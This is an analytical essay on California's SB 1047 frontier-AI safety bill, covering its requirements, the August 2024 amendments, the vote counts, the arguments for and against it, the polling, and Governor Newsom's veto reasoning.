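# SB 1047: its passage in August 2024, Newsom's veto, and how the AI safety community read it

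## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it pass the legislature?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill that the California legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write, publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, and they could have been sued for taking too little care. The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of the companies that build them are headquartered in California, so the law would have reached much of the industry.

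In California, an outside organisation can co-sponsor a bill, meaning it helps draft and promote it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. They were the Action Fund of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, whose director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a check on the power of Big Tech.

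People who worry about AI catastrophe followed the bill closely. Much of their discussion was on LessWrong, a general forum for essays on reasoning and AI risk, and some was on the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical work on making AI systems do what their designers intend.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), placed most duties on the developer of a "covered model". A model trained from scratch was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. If the price of computing fell below one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a company could pass 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million and stay outside the law, so the dollar threshold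 would have kept falling prices from drawing in smaller firms.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model, with its own responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the thresholds for operations by January 2027 and every year after that. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

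Under SB 1047, a laboratory that spent $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had a covered model and all the obligations described below. If it had spent the same amount but used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it would have had no obligations. A software company that spent $2 million fine-tuning the laboratory's model for its own product would have had no obligations as a developer, because its spending was under the $10 million floor. A start-up that trained a small model from scratch for $5 million would have had none either. The start-up would not have faced the bill's checks on data centre customers either, because those applied only to purchases of computing large enough to train a covered model.

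It is harder to say whether the laboratory would have been responsible for what the software company did with the model. Many of the laboratory's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A $2 million fine-tune therefore seems to fall outside it. This looks like a drafting slip, since one would expect a cheap fine-tune to be the standard case of a derivative. The slip would probably have mattered less than it seems, because fine-tuning counted as modification whatever it cost, and the laboratory still had to guard its own model against unsafe modification, test for what others might do by modifying it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of enabling a catastrophe.

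The bill called these catastrophes "critical harms" and listed four kinds. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The third was the same level of casualties or damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same thing would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was any other grave harm of comparable severity. The bill excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the developer's model had not materially contributed.

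### What the laboratory would have owed

Before training a model, the laboratory had to put reasonable cybersecurity in place, including against sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It also had to build the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that outsiders had already downloaded, a limit that mattered to companies that release their models openly.

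The bill also required the laboratory to adopt a "safety and security protocol", a written plan setting out how it would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would apply and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The plan had to be detailed enough for a third party to check whether staff had followed it, and senior personnel had to take responsibility for compliance. The laboratory had to publish the plan, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, give the attorney general the full version on request, and review it every year.

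Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the laboratory had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The laboratory also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year, and the laboratory would publish a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The laboratory had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents included theft of the model and the model acting on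 its own without a user's request.

Most of these requirements depended on "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. No single factor would have been decisive. The comparison with other developers would have pushed those with weaker protocols towards the industry's better practice, but it would have done much less if the whole industry was lax.

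The attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $150 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

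The bill also regulated large computing clusters and protected employees who reported problems. It required cluster operators to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask about their purpose, keep records and be able to cut them off. These rules applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The bill prohibited developers from preventing employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. It defined "employees" to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It also required developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

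A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The last part of the bill would have created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for researchers and start-ups, but only if a later budget appropriated the money. Wiener's office overstated this part when it described the bill as establishing CalCompute itself.

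### The August amendments

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Judging by the official history, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), it met little resistance at first. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Two Assembly committees then approved it, 8–0 in June and 9–1 in July. On 7 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on its suspense file, which holds costly bills to be decided on a single day.

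On 23 July, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had written to the committee's chair. Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main objection was that the state could seek large penalties from a developer before any harm occurred, because the developer's plan fell short of a standard, when nobody yet knew what the right standard was. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and its first use in a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. The company wanted the state to require a published plan, leave the contents to the developer, punish dishonesty about it, and impose liability if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker is not to blame for a terrorist's use of a laptop because it cannot prevent that use, whereas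 an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

Relying on deterrence has a weakness, because in a mass-casualty event most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the damages could exceed what the company could pay. According to the letter, it was nonetheless an advantage that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril".

On 15 August the committee voted 11–3 to release the bill, with amendments that brought it much closer to Anthropic's position. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, summarised the amendments for the co-sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table is based on his summary, with some details from the bill's final text and from Anthropic's description of the earlier version.

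| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as one factor |
| Civil penalties against developers | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Filings with the state | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Statements of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
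| Injunctions | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Closer to ordinary California rules, neither remedy named |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with fewer tasks |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost floor | A $10 million floor that no agency can change |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent in full to the Division | Published with redactions, full copies to the attorney general on request |
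| Tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
| Audit rules | Guidance | Binding regulations, and penalties for auditors who knowingly misstate |
| Contractors | Needed their own whistleblower programmes | Could use the developer's |
| Prices | Uniform price schedules for developers and cloud providers | No such rule |
| Modified models | Original developer's position unclear | Liable only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm |
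| Public information | Exempt if publicly accessible | Exempt only if an ordinary person could reasonably find it |
| CalCompute | Outside the University of California | Within it, if possible |

Calvin also listed a provision letting the attorney general and the Labor Commissioner publish whistleblowers' reports. Most of the changes narrowed the bill, but several made it stricter. The public would now see the protocols, auditors would face binding rules, and a developer could no longer excuse bioweapon instructions by arguing that a trained virologist might have pieced them together from obscure papers.

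Anthropic sent its second letter, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, adding "we are not certain of this". Comparing the July list with the final text supports the halfway estimate. The amendments removed the perjury clause, the pricing rule and the new regulator, but kept the customer checks at computing clusters, the catch-all category of harm and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The final bill was milder than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic had been willing to accept enforcement against a developer that failed to publish a protocol, even if no harm resulted. Under the amended text, the attorney general could seek an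 injunction in such a case but not the penalty based on training costs.

In its August letter, Anthropic still worried that the agency's new powers could bring back prescriptive rules through audits, and that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. Amodei said the burden was feasible for companies like his. His view carries some weight because the bill would have applied to Anthropic, but the company already had the kind of plan the bill required, and some of its competitors did not. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

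### The votes in August

After final amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16 (California State Assembly, *Assembly Daily Journal*, 2024, p. 6719). Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for it, and seven Democrats voted against it. Fifteen members did not vote.

News reports gave other tallies of 41–9, 41–7 and 45–15, while Wiener's office announced 49–15. The news figures probably differ from the official count because of an Assembly rule, quoted by California Globe, that lets a member who missed a vote have the clerk add it later the same day if the outcome does not change. Such additions could be large. In the floor transcript from CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, the announced result on SB 957, another Wiener bill that afternoon, was 46–0, but what appears to be the Journal's entry for the same vote has 66 ayes. All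 three news figures are lower than the official count on both sides, as expected if they were taken before members added their votes.

The official count of 48–16 is the figure to use for the Assembly vote, whatever the reason the press release gave 49–15. Late additions cannot explain the difference, because they never reduce the number of ayes. Both counts total 64 votes, so one member switching from aye to no would explain it, and the Assembly's rules permit switches. But the Journal notes vote changes under other bills that day and none under SB 1047, so an error in the press release seems at least as likely.

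Because the Assembly had amended a Senate bill, the Senate had to accept the changes in a concurrence vote, which it did on 29 August. Wiener briefly summarized the amendments, nobody rose to debate them, and the chair announced a vote of 29–9, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the same count, but the official history gives 30–9. Under Senate rules, which are stricter than the Assembly's, only the President pro Tempore and the Republican leader may add or change a vote after the result is announced (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions About California Legislative Floor Actions*). A late aye added by one of them would account for the difference.

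The bill formally reached Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to sign or veto it.

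## Who urged Newsom to sign or veto, and what did they argue?

In mid-September, Newsom said he was undecided on SB 1047. With a bill like this, he told the Los Angeles Times, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (republished by Government Technology as *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, 2024). AI researchers, unions, women's groups and film stars wrote to him in favour of the bill, while AI companies, investors, trade associations and members of his own party in Congress wrote to oppose it.

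### The letters for signature

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. The next day two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) they said that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that its opposition left them "disappointed but not surprised". They alleged that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between giving up their right to criticise it and losing millions of dollars in equity. They added that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul, and that the bill would make the company show the public it was keeping those promises.

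On 9 September, the day the bill reached Newsom's desk, a much larger group of current and former AI company employees published a statement, which Axios quoted in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They argued that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. Axios reported around 120 signers, while the San Francisco Standard counted 113, of whom 37 then worked at companies that opposed the bill. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

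The statement is good evidence that some of the people who build and test these models thought the bill's main requirement was feasible, and that 37 of them were willing to contradict their employers in public. It is weak evidence of what most staff thought, because the signers selected themselves, the companies employed many thousands of people, and an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, not cared or feared for their job. Five people who gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer signed the opposing open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which had 228 entries, with at least four people listed twice. The ratio of 37 to five means little, because the statement was written to collect signatures from lab employees, while anyone could sign the veto letter.

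In *My takes on SB 1047* (2024), a lab researcher who posts on LessWrong as leogao explained why he signed a letter supporting the bill. He read the full text and checked the legal terms with a law professor recommended by one of the bill's sponsors. He found the bill "quite mild". He wrote that the required plans resembled what the labs already did, but that a law would stop them from abandoning the practice later. He thought the reasonable-care standard was too weak to prevent AI from killing everyone, and that people who opposed the bill because of it were therefore overreacting. He expected a lot of the bill's impact to come from its effect on later regulation, which he guessed would gain momentum if the bill passed.

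On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and Mark Ruffalo, wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1047. A week earlier he had signed bills that gave actors more control over digital copies of themselves. The signers thanked him for those bills and said that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists—it's about protecting everyone", as quoted by the Daily Dot. They claimed no expertise of their own and relied on warnings from engineers and academics. They reminded him that they had voted for him.

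SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the National Organization for Women had already sent letters, which The Verge reported in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). SAG-AFTRA wrote as an organisation whose members' jobs and likenesses were at stake, while the Hollywood signers, including the union's president and chief negotiator, wrote as individuals. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (2024) described the Hollywood letter as the first organised celebrity effort for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's interests.

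Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, doubted that. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, he argued, without naming anyone, that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some even dismissed it, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI". The signers had professed belief in AI's "dazzling" potential, according to MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024), but people lobbying a governor would probably write that whatever they felt. Ball's suspicion is plausible for some of the signers, since Hollywood's actors and writers had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI, but their motives don't determine whether the bill was a good one.

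### The case for a veto, and the replies

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and most of the technology industry's trade associations. KQED reported in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* (2024) that Microsoft took no position. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported the bill.

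The opposition in Congress was more surprising, because members rarely intervene in state bills. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

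The most serious objection concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Larger companies, above all Meta, give away advanced models that start-ups and universities use but could never afford to train. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing such models if they could be liable for what others did with them. She also cited a federal report from July that recommended monitoring open models for the time being rather than restricting them.

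Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, since few people would build on a program that its developer might delete. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, answered her in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place. He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, which is correct under the final text.

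Lofgren's argument about incentives still holds after that correction. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, explained in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* (2024) that a company that releases its code openly has essentially no way to track what others change. Supporters had a better reply when they accepted that the bill might hold back some releases and defended it for that reason. Bengio argued that a company cannot recall an open model, and he wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable. In leogao's reading, the bill would not affect open models in the near future, because they could not contribute enough to a catastrophe. It would discourage a release only if someone could strip out the model's safeguards for under $10 million by known methods, the stripped model could cause a critical harm, and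 the benefits did not outweigh that danger. This is reassuring if developers can tell in advance which models are that dangerous, but people disagreed about whether they can.

Opponents also objected to liability in general. The eight House members thought it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). In *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared the developer to an engine maker who is automatically liable when someone else builds the engine into a dangerous car. They added that a stranger could train a model on weapons data that its developer had never used. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of eight technology and business groups complained more broadly that the bill "regulates model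 development instead of misuse".

The engine comparison describes strict liability, which applies even without fault, but the bill required only reasonable care. As an example, leogao described a company that tests an open model thoroughly and finds that it cannot help make a bioweapon. If someone invents a technique years later that lets the model do so, the company would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have foreseen the invention.

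His readers found a weaker point in his post, where he had written that help with publicly accessible information did not count against a developer. He had left out the bill's requirement that the information be accessible to an "ordinary person." One commenter imagined a brilliant biology teacher on YouTube whose lessons help one viewer build a weapon. Free-speech norms would protect the teacher, the commenter argued, and asked why the maker of an equally good AI tutor should be liable. Another replied that a model gives personal instruction, and that investigators would look hard at any human who had coached a killer one to one. The second commenter also noted that smaller models, which the bill did not cover, already made nearly all public knowledge accessible to ordinary people, so the exemption was wide.

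On vagueness, the Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out a catastrophe. It could, because reasonable care involves weighing costs against benefits and does not demand certainty. Two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, raised a harder problem. In a letter, CTA (2024), they told Newsom that no standards yet existed to measure the risk of misuse. Both this and the employees' claim that testing was feasible can be true, because a laboratory can test whether its model helps with a bioweapon before anyone has agreed what result is good enough. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted in his comment on the open letter for a veto that developers would find it safest to copy one another's precautions, and that this "monoculture" would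 discourage better methods. The bill encouraged such copying to some extent, since courts could compare a developer's plan with those of its peers.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August is the most detailed legal attack on the bill, but much of it was soon out of date. The firm objected to the perjury clause, the undefined phrase "reasonable assurance" and the lack of a cost floor for fine-tuning (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), and amendments later that month dealt with all three. Its constitutional objection still applied after the amendments. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens commerce between states far more than it benefits the state, and the firm put the benefits to California at "essentially nil" because federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction. That reasoning holds only if punishing attackers is enough, and the bill's supporters wanted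 developers to make attacks harder to carry out.

OpenAI's letter (OpenAI, 2024) was mostly about federal authority. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that the relevant experts work in federal agencies, and that states competing to hire them would spread scarce talent more thinly. He wanted national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, with states confined to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The letter listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, describing one as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to research computing and the third as funding education.

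Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that none of these would have protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a dangerous product, and that they did not expect Congress to pass anything that would. If Congress ever did, its law could override California's. Bengio and leogao said they would prefer federal rules, but leogao expected a federal version to become harder to pass if SB 1047 failed. He also doubted that the bill would split the available talent, since its final version created hardly any new bureaucracy. These replies seem to me stronger than the argument they answer, which could be persuasive only if a federal law had some chance of passing.

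Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had made similar threats over the European Union's AI Act without leaving. Lofgren had a better precedent in Meta, which had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. Withholding a product from California, which has a large share of the industry's customers and staff, would have cost a company far more than moving its head office.

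### How the arguments spread, and who had an interest

Michaël Trazzi, who released a documentary about the bill in 2025, traced the opposition's talking points from letter to letter and concluded that they began with Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying, then passed to Li, to the members of Congress, and finally to Pelosi's statement. The later links are well documented, since the House members and Pelosi both cited Li's article prominently, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). The link to Andreessen Horowitz is less certain. Lofgren's letter came five days after the firm's and cites the same news article about Meta's decision in Europe, but the article was recent and anyone following AI policy might have used it.

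Trazzi also alleged several conflicts of interest. He said that Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's start-up, that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team, and that Pelosi had invested in the chip maker NVIDIA. He repeated press reports that Pelosi wanted to help her daughter Christine, a possible rival of Wiener's for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this, telling KQED that her position "has nothing to do with elections". Even if Trazzi's claims are all accurate, they do not show what motivated anyone. Opponents made similar accusations. One signer of the open letter urging a veto wrote that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill.

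According to Trazzi, Anthropic was under pressure from safety-minded employees, who wanted it to support the bill, and from Amazon, a major investor, which disliked the bill's checks on customers of large computing clusters. He says the company settled on a position in between. Anthropic had objected to those checks in July, which fits his account, but the company gave its own reasons for its position.

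Trazzi was critical of the opposition's campaign and called the claims about kill switches on open-weight models false. But he accepted that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing such models, and he thought many of the start-up founders he met at a party held by the bill's opponents were sincerely worried about open source.

### What the polls measured

Both sides also told Newsom that the public was with them. In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found strong support for the bill in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In August opponents circulated a poll that found the opposite, summarised in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). After criticism of its earlier polls, the institute agreed the wording of a third with Ball and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it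 in Collaborative Poll* (2024).

| Poll | Sample | Support | Oppose | What respondents read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% | Both sides' arguments, with opponents accusing supporters of "fear mongering" |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | 28% | 46% | A new state agency, fines for small start-ups and companies leaving; no argument in favour |
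| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | 62% | 25% | The bill's main provisions, then each side's arguments |

The opponents' question was badly loaded. In it, respondents read that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", with no mention of catastrophes or safety. Under the bill's cap on penalties, a $20 million fine for a first violation would have required a model trained with $200 million of computing. Just before this question, respondents had also read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

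The poll with Ball is the most credible of the three because Ball, a critic of the bill, had input on the wording. Support still fell as people learned more about the dispute. It was 54–28 when the pollsters gave longer arguments, and 48–33 when they named prominent people on each side.

The bill trailed by 18 points in one poll and led by 37 in another, a month apart, which suggests that many respondents formed their opinion while reading the question. Politicians have reason to discount such opinions, since few voters will remember them at an election. In the July survey, 47 percent said that their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, and a third were unsure whether Newsom should sign it. The institute described AI as "less salient" than other political issues. Far fewer people felt strongly enough to act. According to the co-sponsors in *Governor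 Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September, in a state of about 39 million people.

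## Why did Newsom say he vetoed the bill, and do his reasons stand up?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He also wrote that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

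Newsom conceded a lot to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face severe consequences, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also explicitly disagreed with OpenAI's argument that national security risks were a federal matter.

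Newsom's concession about protocols is hard to reconcile with his veto, because the bill's main requirement was that developers write, publish and follow a safety protocol. The veto was justified only if the bill's flaws made it worse than having no such requirement.

### Small models and the false sense of security

Newsom was right that the bill left small models out. Suppose a company spent $5 million training a specialised model on genetic data, and the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens. The model would have fallen far below the $100 million cost threshold, so the law would not have covered it until the legislature amended it. The bill's final text covered small models only by letting employees of a company with a covered model report dangers from its smaller ones too.

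A gap like this is normally a reason to extend a law, and the veto left the large models without rules too. In his AI newsletter post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom would have signed a more comprehensive bill. Other supporters added that nobody had opposed the bill for sparing small models. Opponents had wanted guarantees that it would not burden small developers, and supporters had gladly given them. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for stopping a bill that would have "stifled AI innovation" and did not mention small models (CalChamber 2024). A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only large models.

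The supporters' claim needs qualifying because critics had complained that computing power was an arbitrary proxy for danger, as Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, noted in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*. Newsom raised the same issue when he asked whether the law should be based on a model's cost and computations or on "the system's actual risks". One can doubt the proxy without wanting the law to cover small developers, but Newsom went further and warned that small models might be "even more dangerous".

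That warning is hard to reconcile with what Newsom had said on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. There he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

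A law can burden harmless projects and also miss dangerous ones. But putting the bill's duties on small developers would have made the chilling effect worse. In his veto message, Newsom hints only once at another way to deal with small models, when he complains that the bill ignored how people use AI.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

Newsom wrote that the bill should have considered whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These are the usual criteria of use-based regulation, which binds those who apply AI to particular tasks, such as hiring or lending. Model-based regulation instead binds the developer of a powerful model, whatever people later do with it. Newsom did not use these terms himself.

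A developer's duties under the bill did not depend on how its model was used. A laboratory that spent $150 million on a covered model and offered it only for drafting emails would have needed a protocol, tests and audits, just like one whose model ran power stations. If the risk was lower, reasonable care would have required fewer safeguards, but the same procedures. But Newsom was wrong to suggest that the bill set standards for individual functions. The developer had to assess the model as a whole, and a business that used the model to draft emails had no duties under the bill. Zvi made this point too, though he exaggerated when he wrote that a developer had no further duties once it had released a safe model. Annual reviews, audits and incident reports would have continued.

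Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning online, argued in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate technology instead of applications. His view makes sense for many harms. The same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants. When it ranks applicants, the danger depends on the employer's data, whether a person checks the results, and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. The employer is the right party to regulate here because it controls all of these factors, while the developer may not know about any of them.

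Regulating uses works much less well for the catastrophes SB 1047 was about. Suppose a laboratory releases the weights of a general-purpose model, and a terrorist group fine-tunes it to help make a biological weapon. A rule on uses would bind only the terrorists, who are already planning mass murder and would not comply. The laboratory could have tested for this danger before the release, but a purely use-based law would not require it to. The state could regulate other things the group needs, such as DNA ordered from a supplier, but those would not be rules about AI.

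Zvi made a similar argument and extended it to models that act on their own, where there may be no human user to punish. That extension depends on AI systems escaping human control, which Ng regarded as science fiction. The bioterrorism case requires only that a model give real help to an attacker and that the developer's precautions make a difference. The second condition is doubtful for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, leaving developers no reliable precaution except withholding the model. Defenders of open models favor a use-based law in large part because it would spare developers from having to choose whether to withhold a model.

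Use-based rules also have drawbacks, as Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, argued in Hyperdimensional. He doubted that governments would limit such rules to truly dangerous uses. American policy already counts casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure", and he expected "high stakes" uses of AI to expand in the same way until they covered nearly everything valuable. His example was Newsom's own executive order requiring would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball compared this to having to file paperwork with the government before every novel use of a computer, showing that the use would not harm anyone's access to housing, jobs or credit, even if it had nothing to do with them.

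Ball did not estimate how much time or money the paperwork would take contractors, and a condition for selling to the state is milder than a rule for the whole economy. But he was right about who would bear the burden. SB 1047 would have required paperwork from only a handful of laboratories, while use-based rules require it from anyone who applies AI at work, including the small businesses that opponents of the bill wanted to protect. Zvi agreed with Ball about this danger. He also pointed to AB 2013, which Newsom had just signed. It requires developers to publish information about their training data, does not exempt open models, and applies again when someone substantially modifies a system. Newsom had worried that SB 1047 would discourage open-source developers, but AB 2013 applies to far more of them, although it requires much less.

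Lawmakers can regulate AI by both model size and use. The European Union's AI Act sorts many uses by risk, but it also places extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, an opinion column sympathetic to the veto in a magazine for computer scientists, contrasted SB 1047 with the European law, which it described, incompletely, as not focused on model size. California could have combined the approaches in the same way, with SB 1047 for catastrophes and other laws for particular uses. Newsom had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month, so he was already dealing with many of those uses.

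### The demand for evidence

Newsom wrote that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he probably meant a study of how fast dangerous abilities were developing. The bill contained no such study, only a finding that AI "may" have the potential to create novel threats. Wiener called the criticism "patently absurd" because leading researchers had helped to write the bill, but they could still have relied more on their judgement than on measurements.

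A better defence of the bill is that it would have produced evidence, because developers would have had to keep records of their tests. The state's audit rules and guidance would have had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom praised for its evidence-based approach. The state would also have had to update the compute threshold every year to reflect the scientific literature, which addresses much of his complaint that regulation must keep pace with the technology.

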